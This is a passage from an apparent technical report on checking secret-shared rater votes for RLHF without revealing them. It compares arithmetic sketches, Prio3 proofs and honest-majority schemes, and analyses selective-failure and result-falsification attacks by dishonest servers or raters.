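| A unit vector or an abstention, with error of order 1/p² | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Up to w points, divided freely | w + 1 | w + 2 | Order of w² |
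| Exactly w ticks | 3w + 2 | 3 | Order of w^2.38 |

The fourth kind of vote would be useless in a poll, since it allows 50 as well as 1, but private messaging systems need it. Checking it takes a third sum. Boneh and colleagues prove that with only two sums, some malformed vectors would pass with a probability that does not shrink as the field grows. The version with the smaller error uses the weights r_j, r_j² and r_j³, where the r_j are distinct and nonzero. With a 32-bit prime, its error is about 2⁻⁶⁰, so the shares could be half as long as with a 64-bit prime.

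Some of these tests are unsafe when the rater supplies the triple. The earlier argument works because the gap that χ has to cancel changes with the random numbers. Boyle and colleagues apply it to all of their tests, including one for votes of 1 or −1 with weights r_j and 1/r_j, where the servers test whether z₁z₂ = 1. For the vote (50, 0, 0), z₁ is 50r₁ and z₂ is 50/r₁, so their product is 2,500 whatever r₁ is. A rater who adds 1 − 2,500 to c therefore passes every time. Servers should not use this test for likes and dislikes unless they make their own triples.

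The single test for an exact unit vector has a milder form of the same problem. An abstention leaves a gap of exactly 1, so a rater who sets χ to −1 can submit an empty vote and still be paid for it. Testing the sum of the entries separately, as in the original check, prevents this. In the version with the smaller error, a rater who correctly guesses one of the random numbers can choose two false triples that let through a vote like (50, 0, 0). The error is then of order 1/p again, so the third sum no longer helps. The cubic test still works, because a false triple cannot change its degree-3 terms.

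### When a sketch is worth the trouble

For most preference votes, the saving is modest. On NVIDIA's seven-option scale, a sketch replaces seven hidden multiplications with one. The servers could run all seven at the same time, so the sketch would reduce the data they exchange but not the number of rounds.

Sketches are more useful for long vectors. A ranking of ten responses as a unit vector has 3,628,800 entries, so each share takes about 29 megabytes at eight bytes per entry. Boyle and colleagues compress the shares of such a vector with a distributed point function, a pair of short keys that the servers expand into shares of a vector with one non-zero entry. For a vector with 2²⁵ entries, about 33.5 million, each key takes only 3,481 bits. The sketch works on the expanded shares, so the servers still exchange only a handful of numbers per vote, but each server must generate and add up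 millions of entries. With one bit per pair of responses, the same ranking needs only 45 entries. This is probably the better choice, although the servers would have to run a few hundred hidden multiplications to check the bits and exclude circular preferences.

*Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters* (Boneh, Boyle and colleagues, 2020) describes Poplar, a system that uses distributed point functions and a version of the square test. The test is hardened against one dishonest server, and its error is still at most 2/p. Two servers on opposite sides of the United States took 54 minutes to find the most popular strings held by 400,000 clients. Counting votes for known options would be easier, because Poplar's servers did not know the candidate strings in advance.

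*SLIDE* (2026), a protocol for shuffling hidden data, shares a unit vector differently. The sender shares only the position of the 1, written in binary, which takes three digits for eight places. The other parties use a random number to check that each digit is 0 or 1, then expand the digits into the full vector. The result cannot be malformed, but the number of hidden multiplications in the expansion is proportional to the vector's length. On a seven-option scale, a rater could send the unused eighth combination, so the servers would need a rule for it.

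Some sets of vectors have no arithmetic sketch. Boneh and colleagues prove this for vectors that contain a given value somewhere and anything elsewhere, vectors that consist of one unbroken run of ones with zeros around it, and vectors with a given sum of squares. The sum-of-squares case follows from a known theorem about two people who each have a list of items from the same catalogue and want to know whether the lists overlap. The amount they must exchange grows in proportion to the catalogue. If they encode their lists as zeros and ones and add the two vectors, a shared item appears as a 2 and contributes 4 to the sum of squares, while two separate items contribute only 2. A short sketch that tested the sum of squares would therefore let them check for overlap by exchanging a few numbers, which the theorem rules out.

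These results hardly restrict preference votes. A rater who finds every score from 2 to 4 acceptable might send (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), which is a run of ones, but with only five entries, a test that grows with the length of the vote is still practical. The limit on sums of squares matters more for systems that collect long lists of measurements or model updates. *PINE*, by Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, presents a separate protocol for checking the Euclidean norm of such vectors while they remain secret-shared.

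### An implementation that lets the rater choose the weights

Gray and colleagues took their three tests from Boyle and colleagues but changed the protocol in a way that removes its protection against dishonest raters.

In their version, the rater draws the random weights. The rater's device splits the vote into one share per server, computes the weighted sums of each share, and sends every server only the results. With three servers, each receives three numbers, no matter how many options there are. The servers add up what they received and publish the three totals, S₁, S₂ and S₃. The square test requires S₁² = S₂ and S₁³ = S₃, the product test requires S₁S₂ = S₃, and the inverse test requires S₁S₂S₃ = 1.

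This design avoids the hidden multiplication. Because the servers don't know the weights, the totals from an honest vote reveal only a random number and its powers or products, so the servers can publish them safely. But the error bound holds only if the rater doesn't know the weights in advance, and here the rater chooses them.

Suppose a rater sets all the random values to 1 and votes (1000, −999). Powers, products and inverses of 1 are also 1, so every weight in all three tests is 1, and each total is 1000 − 999 = 1. The square test checks that 1² = 1 and 1³ = 1, the product test that 1 × 1 = 1, and the inverse test that 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the vote always passes all three, whatever the size of the field. In the original protocol, this vote passes the square test only if the servers happen to draw the same random number for both options, but here the rater can make the numbers equal.

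The rater does not need a vote to pass, because any nine numbers that add up to 1, 1 and 1 across the three servers will do. With two servers, the product test checks nothing even when everyone is honest, because the paper's formula makes both rows of weights identical and the servers compare a number with itself.

The paper also does not tie the vector that the servers check to the one that they count. In the counting stage, as described, the servers first add up the blinded values they received. These are three numbers per rater, multiplied by weights that only that rater knows, so adding them cannot produce a count for each option. To get the counts, the servers would also need ordinary shares of every vote. The protocol has no step that compares these shares with the blinded values, so a rater could have the servers check (1, 0) and count (1000, −999).

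The servers can fix both faults by drawing the weights themselves after the votes have arrived and computing the sums from the same shares that they will later add up. A rater can then neither prepare for the weights nor swap the vector. But the sums then have to stay hidden, so the multiplication is needed again, which makes this the original protocol.

Gray and colleagues ran their main timings on consumer hardware, with three servers, a 256-bit field and vectors of 100 entries. The client needed about 30 milliseconds for the square and product tests and 45 for the inverse test. The servers took 437 milliseconds for the square test, 474 for the inverse test and 563 for the product test. Checking 100 votes at once took only about four times as long as checking one. At that rate, the servers could process 233,000 votes, about as many as in Community Alignment, in a little over an hour.

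We can infer little from these figures about the speed of a secure check. Gray and colleagues found that the length of the vector made no difference to the servers, but their servers never receive the vector. In a secure version, the servers would compute the weighted sums themselves, which takes little computation for seven options, and exchange at least one more round of messages for the multiplication. Messages between servers already seem to account for most of the delay, so a secure version would probably take somewhat longer per vote but still less than a few seconds.

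They also built a circuit that releases a total only if it reaches a public threshold, so that rare answers stay hidden. To compare a hidden total with the threshold, the servers must first convert it into hidden binary digits. This took 49.4 seconds for 8 bits, 508 seconds for 32 bits and 1,850 seconds for 64 bits. Eight bits would be enough for up to 127 raters. The 2,582 Community Alignment prompts with at least ten voters would require 10,328 conversions, one per response. At 8 bits, doing these one after another would take almost six days. Gray and colleagues call the circuit "incredibly inefficient" and recommend other techniques.

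In a comparison between two responses, the threshold would hide little, because the developer can subtract the released count from the number of accepted votes to get the withheld count. The servers also know how many votes were accepted, so they could withhold all the totals for any comparison with too few voters, a rule that needs no cryptography.

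## Checking a hidden vote with a proof or an honest majority

In a sketch, the servers multiply numbers that neither of them can see, which takes two rounds of messages. Prio, the 2017 system by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, has the rater's device do the multiplication instead, since it knows the vote, and the servers only check the result. The device writes a proof that the vote is well-formed, splits the proof into shares just like the vote, and sends everything in a single message.

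In the original Prio, the length of the proof is proportional to the number of multiplications in the check, and the servers need a Beaver triple to verify it. Two years later, Boneh, Corrigan-Gibbs and three other cryptographers introduced fully linear proofs, which don't need the triple. "Fully linear" means that everything the servers compute from the vote and the proof is a weighted sum, so each server can compute its share alone. If a check repeats the same step many times, the length of the proof grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Prio3, a scheme in the draft standard by Barnes and colleagues, uses these proofs.

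### A proof for a two-way vote

Prio3Count is the version for a single bit x, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. The servers check whether x² = x.

The rater's device picks two random numbers, s and u. It constructs a line f that equals s at 0 and x at 1, and a line g that equals u at 0 and x at 1. Their product, h = f·g, is a quadratic that equals x² at 1. The device sends the servers shares of x, s, u and the three coefficients of h.

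From these, each server can compute its share of h(1) − x, and the two shares add up to 0 for an honest vote. But a dishonest rater could have sent a false h, so the servers use a secret key of their own to draw a random point t, publish their shares of f(t), g(t) and h(t), and check that f(t) × g(t) = h(t).

Suppose the servers work modulo 101, the vote is 1, and the device picks s = 30 and u = 75. Then h(t) = 28 + 49t + 25t². The table shows the check at t = 20.

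| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote x | 64 | 38 | 1 |
| h(1) − x (published) | 96 | 5 | 0 |
| f(20) (published) | 27 | 29 | 56 |
| g(20) (published) | 92 | 18 | 9 |
| h(20) (published) | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The servers accept the vote because 56 × 9 = 504, which is 100 modulo 101. The published numbers don't reveal the vote. For example, f(20) equals 20x − 19s, and the random s hides x. The servers must not pick t = 1, because f(1) is the vote itself.

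If a rater votes 50, the correct h fails the check, because 50² is 76 modulo 101 and h(1) − x is therefore 26 instead of 0. The rater can send a false h that equals 50 at 1, but the false h and the true product are then different polynomials of degree at most 2, so they agree at no more than two points. The servers choose a point at random from the 99 points other than 0 and 1, so the rater has at most a 2 in 99 chance of passing. With a 64-bit prime, the chance is as small as for a sketch.

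Barnes and colleagues replace the points 0 and 1 with field elements called roots of unity, which make longer polynomials faster to compute. They also shorten the upload to 80 bytes. One server receives its shares in full, as six eight-byte numbers, and the other receives a 32-byte random seed that it expands into its shares. Each server publishes four numbers, or 32 bytes.

### A proof for a rating

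For a choice from a longer list, Prio3Histogram encodes the chosen option as a unit vector and checks the two rules separately. The sum rule is easy to check, because each server can add up its own shares. The entry rule requires x² − x to be 0 for every entry x, and the servers can't check this by adding up the differences, because nonzero differences might cancel. For example, modulo 101, the entries of (68, 68, 67) add up to 1, and their differences are 11, 11 and 79, which add up to 0.

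Random weights prevent this. With five options, and the entries handled two at a time, the servers test whether

$$r_1(x_1^2 - x_1) + r_1^2(x_2^2 - x_2) + r_2(x_3^2 - x_3) + r_2^2(x_4^2 - x_4) + r_3(x_5^2 - x_5) = 0$$

If every entry is 0 or 1, the check passes for any weights. Otherwise, the expression being checked is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 2 in the random numbers, so a malformed vote passes with probability at most 2/p.

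The proof works as before, but with more numbers. Each pair of entries requires two multiplications, which take four inputs. For each input, the device constructs a polynomial that passes through a random number and that input's values from the three groups of entries. It combines the four polynomials into one of degree 6, which it describes by seven values. The proof therefore contains 11 numbers, including the four random ones, and the vote contains five. The servers evaluate the polynomials at a secret random point. Each server publishes six numbers: its share of the two rules combined into one result, its shares of the four input polynomials, and its share of the combined polynomial.

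The rater's device needs the weights r₁, r₂ and r₃ to write the proof, but a rater who can choose them freely can cheat, as was possible in the implementation by Gray and colleagues. Prio3 requires the device to derive the weights from the vote. The device hashes each server's share with a random value, hashes the results together, and expands the final hash into the weights. Any change to the shares changes the weights unpredictably. Each server recomputes the hash of its own share, and the servers reject the vote if the final hash doesn't match.

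A rater can still cheat in one way, by privately splitting a malformed vote into shares repeatedly until the resulting weights happen to make the test come out at 0. With a 64-bit prime, this could take around nine quintillion attempts, which a well-funded attacker could manage. Barnes and colleagues therefore require a 128-bit prime, or a 64-bit prime with at least three independent proofs. Prio3Count doesn't have this problem because its only random test uses the servers' secret key.

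Prio3Histogram rejects abstentions. A developer who wants to allow them can use Prio3MultihotCountVec, which lets a voter tick several options, and set the limit to one tick. The device appends the number of ticks to the vote, encoded in binary so that it can't exceed the limit. The servers check that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the stated number equals the sum of the ticks. Barnes and colleagues point out that this version also lets devices add random ticks, as some differential privacy methods require.

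Proofs are more flexible than sketches because a developer can write any rule that uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and Prio3 turns it into a check. For a ranking of three responses with one bit per pair, checking the bits takes three multiplications, and the rule against circular preferences adds two more. By the draft's formulas, such a vote would take 192 bytes, compared with 432 for a vote with a separate entry for each of the six rankings.

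### What each check costs

The next table compares the sizes of proofs and sketches in bytes. The proof sizes come from the length formulas in the draft by Barnes and colleagues, with two servers. The sketch sizes assume a 64-bit prime, a triple from the rater and a 32-byte seed for the second server. Neither includes encryption or the random number attached to each report.

| One rater's votes | Proof: upload | Proof: each server sends | Sketch: upload | Sketch: each server sends |
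|---|---|---|---|---|
| One two-way vote | 80 | 32 | 64 | 24 |
| One five-point rating | 416 | 128 | 96 | 32 |
| 100 two-way votes | 2,480 | 288 | 3,232 | 1,608 |
| 100 five-point ratings | 9,712 | 608 | 6,432 | 1,616 |

Sketches are smaller than proofs for single votes. For the rating, much of the difference comes from the 128-bit numbers and 160 bytes of seeds and hashes. For large batches, proofs need much less traffic between the servers, because the servers no longer exchange numbers for each multiplication. Proofs also need only one round of messages instead of two. In the sketch for a two-way vote, the servers have to multiply the bit by a random weight before testing it. Otherwise, the rater would know exactly how far b² − b is from 0 and could cancel the difference with a false triple.

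The third row uses Prio3SumVec, which checks a list of numbers with one proof. Sending 100 separate Prio3Count votes instead would take 8,000 bytes. With 64-bit numbers and three proofs, the list would shrink to 2,040 bytes, but a single five-point rating would grow to 464 bytes. The draft has no ready-made version for many ratings at once, so the last row assumes the developer writes one, with a separate sum rule for each question. Sending the ratings as 100 separate Prio3Histogram votes would take 41,600 bytes.

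Lists have drawbacks. The servers add them up entry by entry, so every rater must answer the same 100 questions in the same order. With one bit per comparison, a skipped question counts as a vote for A. The servers also accept or reject the whole list, so a bug that corrupts one entry loses the other 99 votes as well.

None of these sizes is a serious obstacle. A choice among four responses takes 400 bytes with Prio3Histogram. At that size, all 233,319 votes in the Community Alignment dataset would come to about 93 megabytes, and the median rater, with 67 comparisons, would upload 27 kilobytes. The rater's device computes only a few short polynomials per vote while the rater reads the next two answers, and with either method it can then go offline.

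Poplar1, the draft's own sketch-based scheme, is larger than the minimal sketches in the table because it also compresses the vector. A vote with five to eight options takes 433 bytes, which is no improvement on Prio3Histogram, but the size grows with the number of binary digits needed to number the options, not with the number of options. A ranking of ten responses would take 1,654 bytes, compared with 58 megabytes for a histogram with an entry for each ranking. The servers would still have to expand the vote or search for the popular rankings.

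Prio3 works with up to 255 servers, and each one after the second adds only 32 bytes to a rater's two-way vote and 96 bytes to a rating. Poplar1 works with exactly two servers.

### Checks that need an honest majority

Prio3 and sketches keep votes hidden as long as one server does not collude. If there are at least three servers and most are honest, the servers can multiply hidden numbers without a triple or a proof from the rater.

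They do this with Shamir secret sharing. To share a number x among three servers, the device picks a random slope a and gives the servers x + a, x + 2a and x + 3a. Any two servers can draw the line through their points and find x at 0, but one server alone learns nothing about x. Suppose x is 1 with slope 5, and y is 0 with slope 7. The servers hold 6, 11 and 16 for x, and 7, 14 and 21 for y. Each server multiplies its two numbers, giving 42, 154 and 336. These three points lie on a quadratic whose value at 0 is xy, and they are enough to compute that value: 3 × 42 − 3 × 154 + 336 = 0. Before the servers can calculate further with the hidden product, they have to turn it back into shares on a straight line.

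*SLIDE*, which has the sender share only the binary digits of the chosen position, uses this kind of sharing and requires fewer than half of the parties to be dishonest. The parties draw a public random number λ after they have received the digits b₁ to b_d, and test whether

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda^{i-1}\, b_i(1 - b_i) = 0$$

If some digit is neither 0 nor 1, the test passes for at most d − 1 values of λ. The servers can compute the whole sum with about as much communication as a single multiplication, so one test can cover all the digits of many votes, such as the 300 digits in 100 five-point ratings.

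The servers then expand the digits into a unit vector. A single digit b becomes (1 − b, b). They expand a longer list of digits by splitting it in two, expanding both parts, and multiplying every entry of one result by every entry of the other. For example, a rater who chooses the sixth of eight options shares the digits 1, 0 and 1, with the lowest first. The last two digits expand to (0, 0, 1, 0) and the first to (0, 1). Multiplying these gives a vector of eight entries with its 1 in sixth place. This takes 12 hidden multiplications, four to expand the last two digits and eight to combine the result with the first.

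A five-point rating uses only five of the eight places. To reject a vote in the last three, the servers could add up their shares of those entries and check that the result is 0. The rater would send nine numbers, or 72 bytes with a 64-bit prime. But *SLIDE* assumes a sharing procedure that already guarantees the three servers' points lie on one line, and providing that guarantee takes extra work.

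The method also works for full rankings encoded as a grid of bits. *SLIDE* uses such grids to shuffle data. The sender shares one unit vector per row, and the parties check that no two vectors are the same. For a ranking, the servers could check that every column adds up to 1, since the rows cannot be malformed.

*Information-Theoretic Secure and Private Voting System* (Hoseini Najarkolaei, Kazempour and colleagues, 2022) uses no servers. Every voter gives a share of their vote to every other voter, and the voters check each other's ballots. A ballot is a unit vector with an extra entry for abstention. The voter also shares its complement, which has a 0 where the ballot has a 1 and 1s everywhere else. The others check that, in every place, the two vectors add up to 1 and their product is 0. Together, these conditions mean that each entry v satisfies v(1 − v) = 0. Finally, the others check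 that the ballot's entries add up to 1.

A malformed ballot has no chance of passing these tests, unlike a sketch or a Prio3 proof. The tests work as long as fewer than a third of the voters are dishonest, because the honest voters can then correct false messages from the rest. In the paper's yes-or-no example, however, the voter shares a 0 in the first polynomial and a 1 in the second, then announces which polynomial is the vote. Because the order is fixed, the announcement reveals the vote, so the voter has to put the two polynomials in a random order.

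The scheme is impractical for paid raters, because a hundred of them would need 4,950 private connections and would all have to take part in several rounds of messages. Hoseini Najarkolaei and colleagues mention a variant in which voters only send out shares, separate workers do the computing, and an authority receives the tally. These roles match those of the raters, servers and developer. The variant would need at least four workers to tolerate one dishonest worker, because the dishonest workers must number fewer than a third of the total.

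*SCIF* (Su, Bangalore and colleagues) combines a proof from the client with an honest majority among the servers. Each client sends one message, as in Prio. If fewer than a third of the servers are dishonest, they cannot stop the count or leave out an honest client's data. In Prio, a single server crash is enough to lose everything. In a test with 500 clients, each with 10,000 inputs, each client needed less than 10 seconds and the servers less than 40. When up to 40% of the clients misbehaved, the whole computation took less than 90 seconds.

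Each client sent slightly more than 2 megabytes. A list of 10,000 two-way votes would take about 167 kilobytes with Prio3SumVec and two servers, so the stronger guarantee requires the client to send roughly twelve times as much data. The comparison is rough because the two systems use different numbers of servers and different kinds of proof. For a rater with a hundred comparisons, the upload would be negligible with either system. Finding four or more independent organisations to run the servers would probably be much harder than sending the data.

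### Standards and existing systems

Prio3 is close to becoming a published specification. The draft by Barnes and colleagues reached version 22 in August 2026. The steering group that reviews such documents opened its poll on the draft on 18 October, and three members had entered "No Objection" by the end of the month. The document will be informational, meaning it describes the method without making it an official internet standard.

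A second draft, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), specifies the messages sent over the web when clients upload reports, two servers check and add them, and the collector requests the result. This one is meant to become an official standard. Version 20 appeared on 21 October 2026 and uses version 22 of the draft on Prio3. The working group has reached consensus but still lists open issues, and it originally planned to submit the protocol in December 2023.

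Software for these drafts already exists, but the details still change. Geoghegan and colleagues give each version its own tag, so a client written for version 19 would need an update to work with servers that use version 20. In version 18, Barnes and colleagues changed the format of the proofs when they halved the number of field elements needed to encode a number within a range.

Su and colleagues list Apple, Google, Mozilla and the non-profit Internet Security Research Group among the organisations that have deployed Prio. Its best-known use in health reporting was during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Apple and Google used it to collect statistics from phones that warned people about contact with an infected person. The reports showed, for example, how many people had received a warning, without identifying them.

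Divvi Up, a service run by the Internet Security Research Group, worked with Firefox engineers in 2022 and 2023 to develop the web protocol. Divvi Up reports that the first pilots collected several types of Prio-based measurements and confirmed in a test environment that the totals were correct. Mozilla's published Firefox code supports three types of report: a number, a list of numbers and a histogram. A histogram report has the same format as a five-point rating, so a developer could collect ratings from a browser without new cryptography.

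The difficulty is more likely to be that RLHF votes are spread over many comparisons, most of which get only one vote. Geoghegan and colleagues designed their protocol for "a large set of clients", such as millions of browsers that all answer the same few questions. Even with more votes per comparison, the developer would have to set up a separate count for each comparison or put many comparisons into one list.

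## What dishonest servers can learn or spoil

The examples so far assumed that every server does the arithmetic correctly. In practice, an operator might want to know how somebody voted, or an intruder might take over a machine. Cryptographers call a server semi-honest, or honest-but-curious, if it follows the protocol while its operator studies every message it receives, and malicious if it may send anything. Some checks that are safe with semi-honest servers reveal votes to a malicious one.

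### Who has to collude to read a vote

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh define privacy against an attacker who controls all but one of the servers, any number of clients, and the network. This attacker must learn nothing about the honest clients' data except what the total reveals. Formally, someone who knows only the total must be able to forge a record, indistinguishable from a real one, of everything the attacker saw. The real record then contains nothing about individual votes that isn't already in the total. Barnes and colleagues let the attacker control the collector as well.

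A developer who receives the totals and also runs one of two servers can't read a vote without the other server's help. But each server does see who voted, on which comparison, and whether the vote passed the validity check. With Prio3, every server has to collude to read a vote, however many there are. Schemes that rely on an honest majority are weaker. With Shamir sharing among three servers, for example, any two can read the vote.

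### The selective-failure attack

Take a vote on two responses, (1, 0) for A or (0, 1) for B, and the square test from the original sketch. Server 1 adds (−1, 1) to its share before it computes its two sums. A vote for A turns into (0, 1), which is well-formed. A vote for B turns into (−1, 2), which is not. With the random numbers 17 and 42, modulo 101, the servers get these results:

| Real vote | Vote after tampering | z₁ | z₂ | z₁² − z₂ | Result |
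|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 42 | 47 | 0 | Accepted |
| B: (0, 1) | (−1, 2) | 67 | 7 | 38 | Rejected |

Server 1 now knows the vote. The separate test of the sum doesn't prevent this, because the numbers server 1 added cancel out. Boneh and colleagues call this a selective-failure attack in *Arithmetic Sketching*. Accepted votes are still counted correctly, because server 1 can tamper with the sums it sends for the check and still add the original share to its total.

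With more options, the server learns from one accept-or-reject bit only whether the rater chose one particular option. But the basic test publishes a number, from which the server can learn more. Suppose server 1 adds 1 to its share of z₁ and changes nothing else. If the rater chose option k, the published result is (r_k + 1)² − r_k², or 2r_k + 1. For the vote (0, 1, 0) with random numbers 17, 42 and 88, the result is 85. Server 1 subtracts 1 and halves the rest to get 42, which is the second random number, so it learns that the rater chose the second option. Multiplying the result by a hidden random number, as Boneh and colleagues suggest, reduces the leak to one bit again.

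If the servers publish their last numbers one after the other, a dishonest server can hide the rejections that might otherwise expose its attack. Server 1 can wait for server 2's number, work out the true result, and then publish whatever number brings the sum to 0, so the vote passes and nothing looks wrong. To prevent this, each server can first send a hash of its last number mixed with a random string, and reveal the number only when both hashes have arrived. A wrong guess by the attacker then causes a visible rejection.

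### Making tampering fail every time

The attack works because the outcome depends on the vote. Boneh and colleagues therefore have the rater's device encode the vote so that a tampered one fails whatever the rater chose. They also show that the rater must supply some extra information, since a server with only shares of the vote can always run the attack.

The device picks a secret random number κ and secret-shares κ, κ², and a second copy of the vote multiplied by κ. For every sum a that the servers compute from the vote, they use the second copy to compute a tag, κa + κ². They then check that each tag matches its sum, without revealing the numbers. If κ is 30, the sum 42 has the tag 2,160, which is 39 modulo 101. To pass the check, a server that changes the sum to 43 would have to add κ to the tag, but it doesn't know κ.

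As printed, however, this encoding has a gap, because a server can also tamper with its share of κ. Suppose server 1 suspects a vote for B in the two-way example. It adds 18 to both sums, subtracts 9 from κ, and adds 46 to the first tag and 1 to the second. If the vote was for B, all the tags fit and the square test passes for every possible κ, but if it was for A, the check fails, so the selective-failure attack works again. Using κ³ instead of κ² in the tags closes the gap for any prime above 3, since the changes no longer cancel.

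The earlier repair in Poplar avoids the problem. There, Boneh and colleagues add a third sum, z₃, which the servers compute from the scaled copy with the same weights as z₁. The servers test whether

$$(z_1^2 - z_2) + (\kappa z_1 - z_3) = 0$$

If a server shifts z₁ by Δ, the result changes by Δ(2z₁ + κ) plus terms that the server already knows. Since κ is random and hidden, the servers learn nothing about z₁ from the result. No server holds a share of κ here, because the device builds κ into the random numbers for the hidden multiplication. Boneh and colleagues mention that sharing κ would also work but "requires care", because servers could add offsets to κ.

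The general method in *Arithmetic Sketching* slightly more than doubles what the rater shares. A seven-option vote grows from 7 numbers to 16, and the servers compute five sums instead of two. For long votes that the device compresses with a distributed point function, the second copy adds almost no data, because both copies have their only non-zero entry in the same place. In Poplar, the repair adds about three numbers to what each server receives, or 24 bytes with a 64-bit prime. Each server sends four numbers to the other. This overhead is small, so there is little reason to leave the repair out of a system for preference votes.

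Prio's proofs don't need a second copy. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh explain that the random starting values of the polynomials, s and u in the earlier example, protect the vote. Without them, a server could add 1 to its share of a two-way vote and adjust its share of the proof to match. The result of the check would then reveal the vote, because a 0 would become 1 and pass, while a 1 would become 2 and fail. With s and u, the numbers the honest server publishes look random for either vote, and so does the effect of any tampering.

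In a paper also called *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, Davis, Patton and colleagues (2023) prove that Prio3, with minor changes to an early version of the draft standard, keeps votes private against an attacker who controls all but one server. The proof requires the servers to fix their secret verification key before any votes arrive, because a malicious server could otherwise choose a key that makes the honest server leak a particular vote. Barnes and colleagues suggest putting a hash of the key in the task's identifier. The proof also requires the rater's device to pick the number attached to each vote at random. A number that is merely unique, such as a counter, is not enough.

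### One server can falsify the total

One honest server is enough to keep a vote hidden, but the total is only guaranteed to be correct if every server is honest. In the count of three votes at the start, the servers sent the developer (4, 14, 8) and (15, 4, 9), which add up to (2, 1, 0) modulo 17. If server 2 sends (13, 6, 9) instead, the developer gets (0, 3, 0), and a 2–1 win for A becomes a unanimous vote for B. Server 2 can do this without knowing any of the votes, by subtracting 2 from its first number and adding 2 to its second. Checking the raters' votes can't prevent this, because server 2 changes its numbers after the check.

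A server can also refuse to send its sum, so that nobody gets a total, or pretend that some votes never arrived. If it discarded every vote but one, the total would be that rater's vote, so the honest server should refuse to finish a count with too few votes.

Cryptographers have mostly accepted this. Boneh and colleagues expect Poplar to be run by two organisations that would gain nothing by corrupting the output but might well benefit from reading the clients' data. Davis and colleagues also treat the two properties separately, but because some applications can tolerate a small chance of accepting a malformed input for a faster system, while none can tolerate the same chance of a leak.

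Protection against false totals also reduces privacy. According to Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, a system with s servers that gives correct results despite k faulty ones can keep data private against at most s − k − 1 colluding servers. The other s − k servers must be able to finish the count alone, so they could also run it on a single vote and learn what it was. With two servers and k = 1, the limit is zero, so either server could read every vote by itself.

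SCIF, the system by Su and colleagues, makes this trade. It uses replicated secret sharing, in which several servers hold each piece of a vote. With four servers, the rater's device can split the vote into four pieces and give each server a different three. Three servers then hold each piece, so if one reports a false sum for it, the two honest ones outvote it. But any two servers together hold all four pieces and can reconstruct the vote. The next table is derived from the two systems' thresholds.

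| System | Servers needed to read a vote | Servers needed to falsify the total |
|---|---|---|
| Prio3, two servers | 2 | 1 |
| Prio3, three servers | 3 | 1 |
| SCIF, four servers | 2 | 2 |
| SCIF, seven servers | 3 | 3 |

### Raters who work with a server

A dishonest server can leak the secret random numbers to a rater, who can then get malformed votes accepted. The server could also wait for the honest server's last number, then publish the number that makes the vote pass. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Input Functionality Against a Dishonest Majority*, point out that Prio's guarantee against malformed data, unlike its privacy guarantee, does not cover clients who collude with a server.

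In a simple count, such a conspiracy adds little, because the server could already corrupt the total alone by changing its own sum. It matters more when the accomplice can read a server's secrets but not alter its output, as with an employee who copies the verification key. It also matters in any system that protects the total from dishonest servers, since malformed votes would then be the easiest way to corrupt it.

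Zhou and colleagues present a protocol that still works if the rater and all but one of the servers are dishonest. Each server has its own secret keys, and the rater's device holds one tag per server for every value. To change a value undetected, the rater would have to change all of that value's tags, which requires every server's keys. Colluding servers can reveal only their own keys, so an honest server will detect the change.

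The rater's device has to take part in a set-up phase before it can vote, whereas a Prio client sends one message and disconnects. After the set-up, voting takes a single round, but only if the device can broadcast, which guarantees that all servers receive the same message. Zhou and colleagues prove that every one-round protocol needs broadcast. Their protocol took about 60 microseconds per logical AND in a test with eight parties on a simulated long-distance network. Checking the entries of a hundred five-point ratings takes 500 multiplications, so it would probably run in well under a second, although multiplying large numbers takes longer than an AND of two bits. The set-up is a small burden for someone who rates responses all day, but a larger one for a chatbot user who clicks on one answer.

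### Who could run the servers

In RLHF, the developer pays the raters, the labelling contractor and the cloud host, so it is hard to find a second operator who can refuse the developer's requests. The following arrangements are extrapolations from private measurement systems.

**The developer runs both servers.** Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh list this among the uses of Prio. It protects against an intruder who breaks into one server and, if the servers are in different countries, against police who seize the machines in one of them. *Don't Eject the Impostor* (Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues, 2024) likewise allows a company that offers predictions from a private model to run two of three servers itself, at separate locations. The paper assumes that the company will follow the protocol because of its reputation and legal obligations. Running both servers doesn't hide raters' votes from the developer,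 who can combine the shares at any time. It is a reasonable defence against theft, provided the developer doesn't rent both servers from the same cloud host, whose administrators might have access to both.

**The developer runs one server and the labelling contractor runs the other.** In a similar example from Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, an app store runs one server and the maker of an app runs the other. An app store can do without any one app maker, but a contractor might depend on a single developer for much of its income and would find it hard to refuse a request for its shares. The contractor also has a reason to tamper if the developer judges its work by how often raters agree. It could then shift votes towards the responses it expects to win. It recruits the raters too, which makes collusion between a rater and a server easy to organise. If it also supplies the web page where they vote,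 that page can record each choice before splitting it into shares, and no protocol between the servers can prevent that.

**The developer runs one server and an independent body runs the other.** Of the three arrangements, only this one gives raters real protection from the developer. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest an outside auditor or a non-profit such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The Internet Security Research Group already offers such a service, and a university or a raters' union could do the same. The developer would probably still have to pay, but it could pay in advance for a fixed term and give the raters a say in choosing the operator. The independent body would need its own cloud host and would have to publish, or at least inspect, the voting software.

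A developer might worry that a union's server would falsify the totals. Brüggemann and colleagues designed protocols for three parties in which one party, identified in advance, may be malicious and the other two follow the rules. The distrusted party can stay idle for most of the computation. If the union were that party, the other two servers could catch it cheating. But the design assumes that the other two don't collude, so if the developer and its contractor ran them, the raters would again have to trust both. Adding the union as a third Prio3 server would better protect the privacy of the votes but wouldn't prevent a server from falsifying the totals.

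### What a rejection reveals, and how to contest it

An honest rater with working software always sends a well-formed vote, so it always passes the check. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) concludes that checking does not reduce honest clients' privacy. Faulty software, however, can make the result reveal a vote. Suppose a two-way vote is encoded as 0 for A and 1 for B, and a bug doubles the number. A vote for A is still 0 and passes, but a vote for B becomes 2 and fails, so everyone with a rejected vote must have chosen B. The bug has the same effect as a selective-failure attack, even though all the servers are honest.

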